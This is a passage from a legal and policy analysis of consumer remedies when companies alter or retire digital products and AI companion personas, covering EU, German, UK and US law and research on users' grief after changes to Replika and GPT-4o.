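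Under the proposed settlement, each buyer who filed a valid claim by 11 June 2026 would receive $7 in cash or $15 in credit at Ubisoft's store. Ubisoft would put $2 million into a fund for these payments, enough for about 286,000 people if everyone chose cash. It would also pay up to $800,000 to the players' lawyers, $185,000 for administration and $5,000 to each of the three named players, for a maximum total of $3 million. The judge scheduled a final approval hearing for 13 November 2026, but the outcome does not appear to have been made public by early December.

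The settlement covers people who bought the game or its virtual content. It excludes players who got the game through a free trial or a game catalogue subscription and bought nothing in it, so they receive no payment but keep their right to sue. Most chatbot users are in a similar position, since they either use a free account or subscribe to a changing set of models.

Users of AI products would also struggle to use the players' main argument. Someone who buys a boxed game may well think they own it, but few people who pay OpenAI by the month can think they own GPT-4o. The claim about in-game currency might apply more easily to AI products, such as a companion app that sold prepaid credits and then closed.

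In France, the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir brought its own case against Ubisoft over The Crew on 31 March 2026 (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026, *Stop Killing Videogames*). Tech4Gamers' *Ubisoft Hit With Fresh Lawsuit Over The Crew Server Shutdown* reports that the association accuses Ubisoft of failing to tell buyers before purchase that the game could expire. The association is also challenging publishers' power to close games whenever they choose.

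### The campaign to keep games playable

The closure of The Crew prompted a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Its supporters want publishers to leave games playable after ending support, for example by releasing an offline version or letting players run their own servers. More than 1.29 million people signed its European petition, which obliged the European Commission to consider new legislation.

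In June 2026, the European Commission declined to propose a duty to keep games playable, concluding in *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) that it would be disproportionate. Such a duty could interfere with publishers' copyright and trade secrets, add engineering costs, and expose players to security risks once the publisher stopped maintaining the game. The Commission also thought that existing consumer law already gave players important protection, including partial refunds in some cases. It plans to explore a voluntary industry code of conduct with better standards for closing games and clearer labels warning that a game may end.

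The campaign then tried to get its demands into the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the EU is still preparing, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). It also had a setback in California that month, when a bill called AB 1921 failed in a state Senate committee, as Holt's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* (2026) reported on 30 June. Rodriguez-Amat writes that the committee passed the bill, which appears to be wrong. The bill would have required publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale or download, and to provide a way to continue playing after a closure unless security or legal reasons made that impossible. A California law from 2024 requires sellers to tell consumers clearly when a digital purchase gives them only a licence. That law addresses the misunderstanding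 in the Ubisoft case but does not require publishers to keep games running.

Members of the #keep4o movement make a similar demand when they call on OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. But the games campaign has told the Commission that it is concerned only with future games, whose developers could plan for a closure from the start, while the GPT-4o campaign wants a company to release a model it has already built. The security objection is also stronger for GPT-4o, because people could keep using a published model whose manner had harmed some users. Consumer groups also told the Commission that some single-player games contact a server only to check who is playing, so a publisher could easily keep them working. ChatGPT would be harder to keep working because it needs a server to write every reply.

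### The consumer groups' complaint about software tethering

Consumer groups use the term software tethering for making a device's functions depend on software tied to the manufacturer's servers, which lets the manufacturer change or disable the device after selling it. In September 2024, Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024), supported by organisations such as iFixit and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the FTC for clear guidance on this practice. They argued that it is often unfair and deceptive to disable a purchased device or start charging a subscription for its features, and that companies had continued to do so after the Revolv investigation.

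The companies in these examples treated existing customers differently. Happiest Baby moved several features of its $1,695 Snoo bassinet into a plan costing $19.99 a month, but let existing owners keep them for free. Anyone who bought a bassinet from those owners would have to pay. In May 2024 Spotify told people who had bought its $89.99 Car Thing that support would end in December. It offered them no refund at first, but later refunded some subscription payments to customers who complained. The maker of the iKamand, a $250 temperature controller for barbecue smokers, abruptly shut it off in July 2023. Ecobee supported its first smart thermostats for 16 years, and they could still control the heating after support ended.

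Happiest Baby gave its existing customers a form of legacy access, similar to what Luka offered in March 2023 to people who had joined Replika before February. Both companies could withdraw a feature from new customers without taking it from people who had paid for it. Legacy access is harder to justify when a company withdraws a feature because it is dangerous, since early customers are no safer than later ones.

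The groups asked the FTC to set standards in five areas:

- Companies should print a guaranteed minimum period of support on the packaging.
- A product's core functions should work without an internet connection or further updates.
- Companies should provide ways to reuse a device after support ends.
- Competitors should be free to make tools that keep abandoned devices working.
- The FTC should teach manufacturers to design products that last.

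The first request would help chatbot users most. Consumer Reports had examined the published documents of 22 appliance brands and found that only three stated how long they would supply updates. AI companies could state how long they will keep a persona available. If OpenAI had advertised GPT-4o as available until at least August 2026, for example, subscribers would have known how long they could rely on it, and OpenAI would have been free to retire it afterwards.

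The request for offline functions would do little for them. The groups accept that some companies cannot let customers keep using a product without support. They want the FTC to treat such products as subscriptions and require companies to market them that way. ChatGPT Plus is already sold as a subscription, so the groups' objection to devices that look like purchases but behave like subscriptions does not apply to it. Replika's lifetime plan is closer to the products they object to.

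In November 2024 Debevoise thought the FTC was unlikely to act before the new administration took office in January. The agency had issued fewer than ten rules under its formal procedure since 1975, and they had taken six years on average. Informal guidance would be quicker but would not bind anyone, so the FTC would still have to prove that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. Debevoise also expected more challenges to the agency's view of unfairness, because the Supreme Court had ruled that year that courts need not defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The FTC could still sue an individual company at any time.

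### A chatbot advertised as warm

| | PlayStation 3 | Revolv hub | The Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers bought | Games console with Other OS | Home hub, $299 | Online racing game |
| What they lost | Other OS or the PlayStation Network | The whole device | The whole game |
| Company's stated reason | Security or intellectual property | None in the FTC's letter | None in the settlement notice |
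| Main complaint | Misleading advertising | Unfair shutdown | Misleading sale of a licence |
| Result | Six claims revived in 2014 | Investigation closed in 2016 | Proposed settlement in 2026 |
| Sum per customer | None awarded in the ruling | Full refund | $7 cash or $15 credit |

Suppose a company advertises a $20-a-month chatbot as warm and caring, says nothing more specific, and retrains it six months later to be more reserved. A subscriber who sued would first have to show that the advertisement had described something definite. A court can check whether a console runs a second operating system, but it has no agreed measure of warmth. The company would probably call the description "puffery", meaning promotional exaggeration that nobody is supposed to take as fact. Ubisoft used that defence in another lawsuit, over calling its game Skull and Bones "AAAA", according to GamesRadar+'s *Ubisoft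 argued calling Skull and Bones an AAAA game wasn't "misleading"*.

The subscriber would have a better chance if the advertising promised something more specific. Erotic role play was a distinct feature, and Replika's users could tell when it was gone. A model's name is also specific, so a plan advertised as including GPT-4o would be easier to enforce than one promising a friendly assistant. A company that lets users set a chatbot's warmth, as OpenAI now does, may give the word "warmth" a more definite meaning. If the setting stopped having any effect, users could point to a function that no longer worked.

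The price the subscriber paid affects how much a successful claim is worth. The PlayStation owners argued that they had paid a premium for the removed feature, and the chatbot's subscriber would need to argue the same. That is easiest if the warmer persona is available only on a more expensive plan. Even then, the subscriber had the persona for the six months before the change, so they lost only the premium they paid for the days after it. A subscriber who had paid for a year in advance could claim half the year's premium. A free user could not sue under California's false advertising or unfair competition statutes, because both require a loss of money or property.

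The PlayStation owners and The Crew's players brought class actions, which OpenAI's and Character.AI's terms forbid. The FTC could still act on behalf of all of a provider's customers.

Notice would help the monthly subscriber more than it helped Revolv's owners. Nest announced the shutdown about 11 weeks ahead, but the owners had already paid their $299, and FTC staff were still concerned. A monthly subscriber who hears of a change at least one billing period ahead can cancel before paying for the altered product. A general warning in the terms is less useful to the company, since Sony's warning about lost functionality defeated a warranty claim but not the advertising claims.

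Refunds were the main reason the Revolv investigation ended, and a chatbot company could afford them more easily, because the unused part of a monthly subscription is worth at most $20. If the company returned that money promptly, its subscribers would have little financial loss to sue over. But the European Consumer Organisation, an association of consumer groups, told the Commission that players mainly wanted to keep their games rather than receive compensation. People attached to a persona are likely to want to keep it too. None of these three disputes ended with a company having to restore what it had removed.

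## European and British rules on changing a digital service

The American disputes depended on general rules about advertising, warranties and unfair conduct, but the European Union has a rule specifically for companies that change a digital product people are already using. It is Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which covers consumer contracts for digital content and services, including cloud software. Member states have applied the directive through their own laws since 1 January 2022. Article 19 covers only contracts made from that date, so it applies to every ChatGPT subscription but not to a lifetime Replika plan bought in 2021. Member states generally may not make the directive's rules stricter or looser, and a company cannot use its terms to take away the rights the directive gives consumers.

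### The standard a service must meet

The directive centres on conformity, which means that a service is what the customer is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, it must have the features, quality and functionality that the contract requires. Under Article 8, it must also be fit for the usual purposes of such services and have the qualities that are normal for them and that a consumer can reasonably expect. The company's public statements, especially its advertising, count towards those expectations. The service must also match any trial version offered before the sale, which could help someone who bought an annual plan after trying an affectionate AI companion.

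A subscription must meet both tests for as long as it runs. A company can supply something below the normal standard only if it tells the customer exactly which characteristic falls short and the customer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. A line in the terms saying the service will evolve is not enough.

The company must also supply any updates needed to keep the service in conformity and tell customers about them. The directive mentions security updates but not updates that protect users' mental health. Still, a chatbot that endorses delusions is hardly fit for its usual purposes, so OpenAI arguably owed its European subscribers the April 2025 rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o. Fitness also depends on existing law, so a change that a child-safety rule requires would probably count as a necessary update too. Article 19 does not restrict necessary updates.

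People with free accounts may also have these rights. The directive applies when a consumer provides personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or comply with the law. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, so the directive probably covers many of its free users in the EU. A free user can't get a price reduction, but can end the contract over even a minor defect.

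### The conditions for other changes

Article 19 deals with changes that go beyond what conformity requires. A company may make one during a subscription if it meets these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The company informs the consumer clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the company gives notice reasonably in advance. The notice must describe the change, its date and the consumer's options, and must come on a durable medium, such as an email that the consumer can keep.

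A consumer who suffers more than minor harm can also end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change itself, whichever is later. They lose this right if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no additional cost and that version still conforms. A provider therefore could not avoid cancellations by keeping a harmful persona available if that persona made the service defective.

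### A German subscriber who lost GPT-4o

Suppose a woman in Cologne pays €23 on the first of each month for ChatGPT Plus and mainly uses GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Section 327r of the German Civil Code implements Article 19, so she can rely on it in a German court. OpenAI did not say that GPT-4o was unsafe, which makes it hard to argue that it had to retire the model to keep the service in conformity.

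OpenAI would first need a contract that allowed the change and gave a valid reason for it. It has separate terms for European consumers. If those terms give the same reasons as its terms elsewhere, which include safety and ordinary development, a court would have to decide whether "ordinary development" is specific enough to count as a valid reason. Valid reasons under the directive's preamble include adapting the service to a new technical environment or to more users, and "other important operational reasons". Concentrating on the models most people use might qualify as an operational reason, but if any product decision qualified, requiring a valid reason would restrict companies very little.

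The change cost her nothing extra, since the price of Plus stayed the same. OpenAI also announced clearly what would happen and when. But a post on OpenAI's website is not a durable medium, because the directive requires information addressed personally to the consumer. OpenAI would have had to send her a message that also explained her right to leave.

The directive does not define "reasonably in advance" in days. Under its preamble, what is reasonable depends on the nature and purpose of the service, the circumstances and the parties' usual practices. She could cite Altman's promise of plenty of notice and the longer notice that business customers received. OpenAI could answer that she pays by the month and would have until 15 March to end the contract. A court would have to decide whether the notice must give her enough time only to cancel or also to move her work to another model.

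She has the right to leave only if losing GPT-4o did more than minor harm to her use of ChatGPT. Under the preamble, that harm should be assessed objectively, based on the service's purpose and the main features normal for its type. Her grief would therefore count for less than the difference between the models. It is also uncertain whether a persona is one of those features. The directive defines functionality as a service's ability to perform its functions with regard to its purpose. A companion app's purpose is to provide companionship, so its manner is probably part of its functionality. ChatGPT has a much broader purpose, and OpenAI would say that the newer models write and answer questions at least as well. Her best reply is that GPT-4o was a named option in the menu, available only to paying customers, so she doesn't have to prove that warmth in general is a feature.

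Under the directive, the consumer would have had no right to terminate if OpenAI had let her keep GPT-4o at no extra charge. The paid legacy tier that the #keep4o campaign wants would not have qualified for this exception.

### What she could recover

If OpenAI met all the conditions and she ended her contract on 20 February, it would have to refund the unused eight days out of 28, or about €6.60, within 14 days. A monthly subscriber therefore gains little, but someone who had paid a companion app for a whole year on 1 January could recover about 86 per cent of the price by ending the contract on the same date.

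If OpenAI failed to meet the conditions, she might have stronger remedies, but she would also have to show that the service no longer conformed. According to the preamble, a consumer keeps the ordinary remedies when an improper modification "results in a lack of conformity", so a late or incomplete notice may not be enough by itself. If she proved a lack of conformity and ended the contract on the same day, she could also recover what she paid for the eight days since the retirement, for a total of about €13.

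Under Article 14, she could first demand that OpenAI bring the service back into conformity, which might mean restoring GPT-4o. OpenAI could refuse if this was impossible or would cost too much given the value of the service and the seriousness of the defect. Because developers still had the model, OpenAI would have to argue that restoring it cost too much, and the balance between cost and value would change if thousands of subscribers made the same demand. If that argument succeeded, she could keep ChatGPT and ask for a lower price, or end the contract unless OpenAI proved that the defect was minor. National law decides whether she could also claim damages.

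A subscriber who leaves ChatGPT can ask for a free, machine-readable copy of the material she created there, unless it is useless outside the service. Data protection law governs any personal data in that material. Neither rule entitles her to a copy of the model.

A German who subscribed to Replika in 2022 would have had a better case when Luka removed erotic role play in February 2023. The loss was probably more than minor harm, and the Italian order was a doubtful reason for removing the feature in Germany. Luka could have relied on the exception for keeping the old version once it restored the feature for existing customers. Before then, someone with a lifetime plan could have ended the contract and claimed a refund for the remaining period. To calculate that refund, a court would have had to decide how long a "lifetime" plan lasted.

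### Advertising on Amazon Prime Video

German courts have disagreed about a change to the Amazon Prime subscription. On 3 January 2024 Amazon emailed Prime customers to say that films and series on Prime Video would contain limited advertising from 5 February. Customers could avoid it by paying €2.99 a month on top of the normal €8.99. Those who did not pay also lost the best picture and sound quality and Watch Party, a function that let people in different places watch a film together.

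In *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (2025), the Munich regional court LG München I held that Amazon had misled its customers by implying that it could increase the advertising in its films without their consent. Amazon's terms did not specify how much advertising films would contain, but the judges relied on what customers had received until then and on Amazon's own email, which repeatedly called the new arrangement a change. They considered the change very large because Amazon charged an extra fee of almost a third of the subscription price to reverse it. The court ordered Amazon to email affected customers a correction once the judgment became final. It had not become final by July 2026.

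That month the Bavarian Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in a claim for damages. A consumer organisation brought the case on behalf of customers, 180,306 of whom had registered by January 2026. It sought at least half the subscription fees paid since the change by those who had not bought the advertising-free option. In BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), the judges held that Amazon had never promised Prime Video without advertising. They reasoned that a company does not take on a duty to continue something merely by doing it for years, since otherwise everything it did would become an obligation. They also held that the terms did not promise Watch Party or a particular picture quality. For the objective test, the judges compared Prime Video with other streaming services after February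 2024, and the claimants accepted that advertising was common on those services.

The Bavarian approach would make it very hard for the woman in Cologne to show a lack of conformity. She would need a contract term or a relevant public statement promising GPT-4o, since months of access would not be enough. Comparison with other services would also weaken her case, because AI companies regularly retire models. If every provider made its chatbots less affectionate at about the same time, a reserved manner would soon be normal. Under the Munich court's approach, she could argue that OpenAI made GPT-4o part of the paid service when it restored the model for paying customers only. She would still lack the clearest evidence in the Amazon case, a price for keeping the old version.

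Other parts of the Bavarian judgment could help users. The judges said that if Prime Video had been defective, every subscriber in this group would have suffered the same monthly loss, because what mattered was the opportunity to use the service. By that reasoning, OpenAI could not reduce a subscriber's damages by showing that she rarely chose GPT-4o. The judges also mentioned the €2.99 surcharge as a possible measure of the loss. But they rejected the part of the case concerning people who had paid the surcharge, partly because each would have had to prove that Amazon's email caused them to pay it. A group of chatbot users claiming they relied on an executive's promise would face a similar problem.

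Neither court used section 327r to decide whether Amazon could make the change, so the litigation did not settle what "valid reason" and "reasonably in advance" mean. LG München I thought the section did not apply because Prime Video was not a continuous supply of a digital product. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, whose preamble gives open-ended membership of a social network as an example of continuous supply. A streaming subscription and ChatGPT Plus both look much the same.

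Amazon also lost a case about the price of Prime, as the insurer ARAG reported in *Einseitige Preiserhöhung bei Amazon Prime unwirksam* (2025). The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW had objected to letters in which Amazon blamed inflation for the increase without showing its calculation, and treated customers' agreement as unnecessary. A customer who challenges a price rise has an easier starting point than one who has lost a persona, because the contract always states a price.

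### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU's legal system before member states had to apply the directive, and its own rules on digital content are in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. When a trader reserves the right to modify the content, section 40 requires the modified version to meet the same standards. The trader may improve features or add new ones, as long as the content still matches its description.

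| | EU directive | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Free users who provide data | Often covered | Not covered by the digital content rules |
| Power to make changes | Contract must give a valid reason | A term allowing changes without a valid reason may be unfair |
| Notice of a harmful change | Reasonably in advance, on a durable medium | No specific rule |
| Leaving because of a change | Free of charge within 30 days | No specific right |
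| Remedies for substandard content | Correction, price reduction or termination | Repair or replacement, then a price reduction |

A British subscriber to ChatGPT Plus would struggle to bring a claim under section 40 unless OpenAI had described the plan as including GPT-4o. If it had, the subscriber could ask for a price reduction of up to the full price. They could also challenge the contract term that allowed the change. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a trader alter the characteristics of digital content without a valid reason, but a court would still have to find that the term created a significant imbalance against the consumer.

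It is unclear whether British courts would treat ChatGPT as digital content or as a service, and a subscriber might prefer that they treat it as a service. Under section 50, what a trader says or writes to a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy the service or making a later decision about it. Someone who kept paying for Plus because Altman had promised plenty of notice could try to enforce that promise as a contract term. This claim avoids some of the difficulties of promissory estoppel in California, but the subscriber would still have to prove that the promise affected their decision and persuade the court that OpenAI said something "to the consumer" in a post on X.

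### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act came into force. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Accompanying proposals would amend the laws on consumer rights and electronic privacy. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 would presumably stay as it is.

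The proposal focuses more on how companies influence customers than on whether they keep a product the same. Article 10 would ban any business that sells to consumers online from using interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate them. A companion that pleaded with a user not to cancel could fall under that ban. The proposal would also redefine vulnerability to include people who have suffered a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgment, which could cover a grieving person talking to an imitation of a dead relative. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

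Under another provision, companies selling companion apps would have to remind customers before a free trial became a paid plan and get their active acceptance, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*. Customers would have a clear chance to decide whether to pay, but no assurance that the persona they had tried would last.

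Consumer advocates have mainly wanted the proposed Digital Fairness Act to make AI companions less manipulative. Sciences Po's law clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI for a report with the consumer association BEUC, and concluded that existing EU law offers limited protection against designs that encourage dependency. The clinic called for the Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. Whether the proposal goes far enough is still debated. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists the proposal's treatment of AI agents among the questions that need closer study.

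If the Act became law, it could cause companies to change personas. The Commission could add manipulative designs to a list of banned practices without a new law. A provider that removed a banned trait from a companion would probably be making an update needed for conformity. It would have to tell users about the update, but they would have no right under Article 19 to advance notice or to end their contracts early.

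## Evidence that users are harmed, and whether the law compensates it

A European subscriber who lost GPT-4o might recover a few euros, although some users described the loss as a bereavement. To claim more than a refund, a user has to prove a kind of harm that courts compensate. Researchers have good evidence that sudden changes upset attached users, but they know much less about how severe the distress is, how long it lasts and how many people feel it.

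### The Replika studies

The most detailed evidence comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who surveyed Replika users, analysed what they posted when Luka removed erotic role play in February 2023, and ran experiments with users of several companion apps.

In one survey, Replika users rated their satisfaction, closeness and sense of support in different relationships. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three measures, and below only a close family member. The respondents came from Replika's online communities. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been more solitary than most people.

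A second survey asked 120 users to imagine that Replika, a pet and several favourite products no longer existed. Expected mourning averaged 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand on a 100-point scale. Users expected to be as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. These are predictions, and people often misjudge how they will feel. Replika's chief executive helped to post the survey on the company's channels, which probably attract its most loyal customers.

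To find evidence of a real loss, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points, but had barely changed across the same dates a year earlier. It stayed high on almost every day until the data ends at the end of February, so it is unknown how long the increase lasted.

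Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds. The researchers also read samples of the posts, because software can misread tone. Of 100 posts the software labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. Of 100 posts about serious mental-health problems, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, and 32 of those blamed changes to Replika.

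A separate survey shortly after the removal measured whether users felt their companion was still the same one. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, reports that users who felt a greater change in their companion's identity also reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is a correlation, and people who were already distressed may have been more likely to feel that their companion had gone.

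Two experiments, with 320 and 302 participants, tested cause and effect by randomly assigning users of companion apps to imagine different updates.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to return to the original | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 |
| Companion becomes cold, with an option to return | 39 |
| Second experiment: no change | 14 |
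| Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Companion is more capable, but loves over 600 other users | 40 |

The option to return to the original reduced expected mourning by about 12 points, or 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It worked mainly by making people less likely to see the cold companion as a different one. But people given the option still expected to mourn much more than those whose companion had not changed. The second experiment suggests that a provider cannot assume an improvement is harmless. Participants agreed that better language skills made the companion more capable, yet expected mourning rose by 0.36 standard deviations, and by one standard deviation when the improvement also made the relationship less exclusive.

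De Freitas and colleagues published a newer version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 that also covers the launch of GPT-5. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) summarises its results, which come from 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants in all. After both Replika's update and the GPT-5 launch, people wrote more negatively, described the change as a loss and wanted the earlier version back. The GPT-5 launch did not remove a sexual feature, so the reaction to Replika's update was probably about more than sex.

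### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* examines whether such reactions are common across platforms and identifies 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Providers or news reports attributed 15 of them to safety or regulation, 11 to commercial or organisational reasons and five to product development, with one counted twice. The paper included an event only if users had lost access completely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. The list therefore leaves out changes that users accepted or welcomed.

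They coded each event as high or low on four risk factors:

- Relational discontinuity is high if the change removes or severely restricts a way of relating to the companion (22 events).
- Transition-support deficit is high if users get no practical help, such as a chat export, legacy access or a refund (22 events).
- Communication deficit is high if the provider did not adequately explain the change beforehand (20 events).
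- Population vulnerability is high if the change directly affects a group such as children or people with mental-health conditions (9 events).

The coding depends on what users can still do after a change, not on how upset they were. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering scored low on relational discontinuity because users still had access to the model, while GPT-4o's later removal scored high.

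For 19 of the events, the researchers could identify a start date and find enough discussion to measure changes over time. They analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software estimated the daily share of posts expressing anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers also used a list of grief-related words to measure emotional intensity and how positive the language was. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as comparisons to account for wider changes in online discussion.

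The statistical model has the following basic form, where *t* is the day relative to the event:

expected expression = baseline + earlier trend × *t* + comparison forums + θ + ψ × *t*

The last two terms apply only from the day of the event. θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend. The model uses the logarithm of the odds for the five shares, so a θ of 0.1092 for suicidal expression means the odds rose by 11.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of posts had contained such language before the event, about 1.11 per cent would contain it afterwards.

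| Expression | Average immediate rise in odds | Extra rise with high relational discontinuity | Extra rise without transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |

A dash marks a result that failed the researchers' reliability test, which limits the expected share of results pointing in the wrong direction to 5 per cent. Some results that passed are still imprecise. The average change in suicidal expression, for example, could plausibly be anything from a 1 per cent fall in the odds to a 25 per cent rise.

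The average rise in stress faded over time and, at the estimated rate, would disappear after about 15 days, just beyond the period studied. The researchers found no reliable decline in suicidal expression, but two weeks may be too short to detect one. Poor communication made no reliable difference at first, but the odds of depressive language then grew by an extra 1.4 per cent a day. Population vulnerability made no reliable difference, though this may only reflect how few events involved vulnerable populations.

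It is also uncertain how much worse any individual felt. The classifiers learned word patterns from forums such as r/SuicideWatch, and someone who writes that a companion has "died" may use some of the same words as someone who wants to die. The mix of people posting can also change. Daily posts on the Replika forums quadrupled after the removal, and an influx of upset users raises the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health has worsened. Puzzlingly, disruptions with high relational discontinuity led to both more intense grief language and more positive language, perhaps because people were writing fondly about companions they had lost.

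### Grief and attempts to repair the loss

Some users say they have lost a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* describes Banks's study of 58 people who used Soulmate around the time it closed. Many called the closure a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found similar grief after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Users had developed their own terms for the manner of particular models, and they shared ways to preserve a companion, including custom GPTs with written instructions about its style. After the change, one user's companion said that it was not the same, which made the loss harder to deny.

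Users disagree about whether a companion remains the same on different software. Soulmate's users had to believe it could, or they would have had no reason to rebuild their companions elsewhere. A GPT-4o user whom Lai quotes believed the opposite: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Exported chats may be valuable to the first kind of user and nearly useless to the second.

One possible explanation, from Ru, is that users recognise a companion by its voice or appearance, its usual behaviour and their shared history, and that the importance of each depends on the relationship. A user might still accept a work assistant after a change of tone that would end a romance with a companion. Ru also predicts that people will accept a change more readily if they helped to choose it. Nobody has tested the whole theory, and it mainly concerns physical robots.

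Control over the change seems to affect users' anger more than their grief. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27 per cent of the 1,482 posts in Lai's study showed emotional attachment. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to demand rights or fair treatment. But according to The Decoder, the share expressing grief and attachment stayed between about 13 and 17 per cent regardless of how strongly the writer felt coerced. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a fairer process could reduce protest without doing much for grieving users.

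Warning people may ease their grief. *Disrupted Companionship* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly. The benefit was greatest for the most attached participants. The experiment was short, however, so the result may not apply to people who lose a companion after two years.

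*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) covered a wider range of losses by using a language model to search 307,717 Reddit posts for accounts of discontinued companions. Users' reactions depended on whom they blamed, whether they thought the loss was final, how much control they felt they had and how human they considered the companion. Like most of this research, the study relies on people who chose to write publicly about their companions, mainly in English. Chinese users have expressed similar feelings since providers withdrew companions in July 2026. Some describe an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

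### How many users are strongly attached

Only a small share of ChatGPT's users seem to be strongly attached to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI developed the measure itself, and what counts as heightened attachment is a matter of judgment. In a classification of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This is a share of messages rather than users, and many of those messages may have been requests for advice about a spouse.

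Attachment is far more common on companion apps. In the two Replika surveys described above, 37 and 49 per cent of respondents regarded their companion as a partner, but both samples came from fan communities. The first experiment drew its participants from a general research panel. Of these, 55 per cent regarded their companion as a friend, and most did not pay for a subscription.

These terms do not describe a medical condition. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences*, a systematic review, likewise finds that the evidence does not establish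 that dependency on AI companions is a clinical disorder. A person can grieve deeply without having a clinical disorder, but a court will usually expect medical evidence.

### People who were better off

The research includes little about users who were relieved by a change. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnographic study, reports that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable, while others mourned its predecessor. People who quietly moved on probably posted less about the change than people who were upset.

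Some attached users may also benefit from losing a companion, at least eventually. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both vulnerability to a product's withdrawal and the absence of a natural end to the relationship as potentially harmful traits. The analysis is speculative, and no study described here followed users for long enough to tell whether losing a companion left them better or worse off.

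The closest experimental evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. But 84 per cent of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and all had agreed to a temporary break, so their position was very different from that of a Replika user who lost a partner overnight.

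These gaps matter less to a court than to a regulator, which needs to know a change's overall effect on users to decide whether it was worthwhile. A court hearing one person's claim needs evidence about that person, and the studies can at most show that the harm was foreseeable. After the Replika protests of 2023, a provider would struggle to argue that users' grief was unforeseeable.

### The economic loss rule

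The law does not always compensate foreseeable harm. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, an article on law and ethics, mentions users whose AI companions lost their personalities after updates, without explanation. It concludes that the law barely addresses a companion that performs as promoted and whose provider discloses that it is artificial. Under American law, such users face two main obstacles, one concerning money and the other distress.

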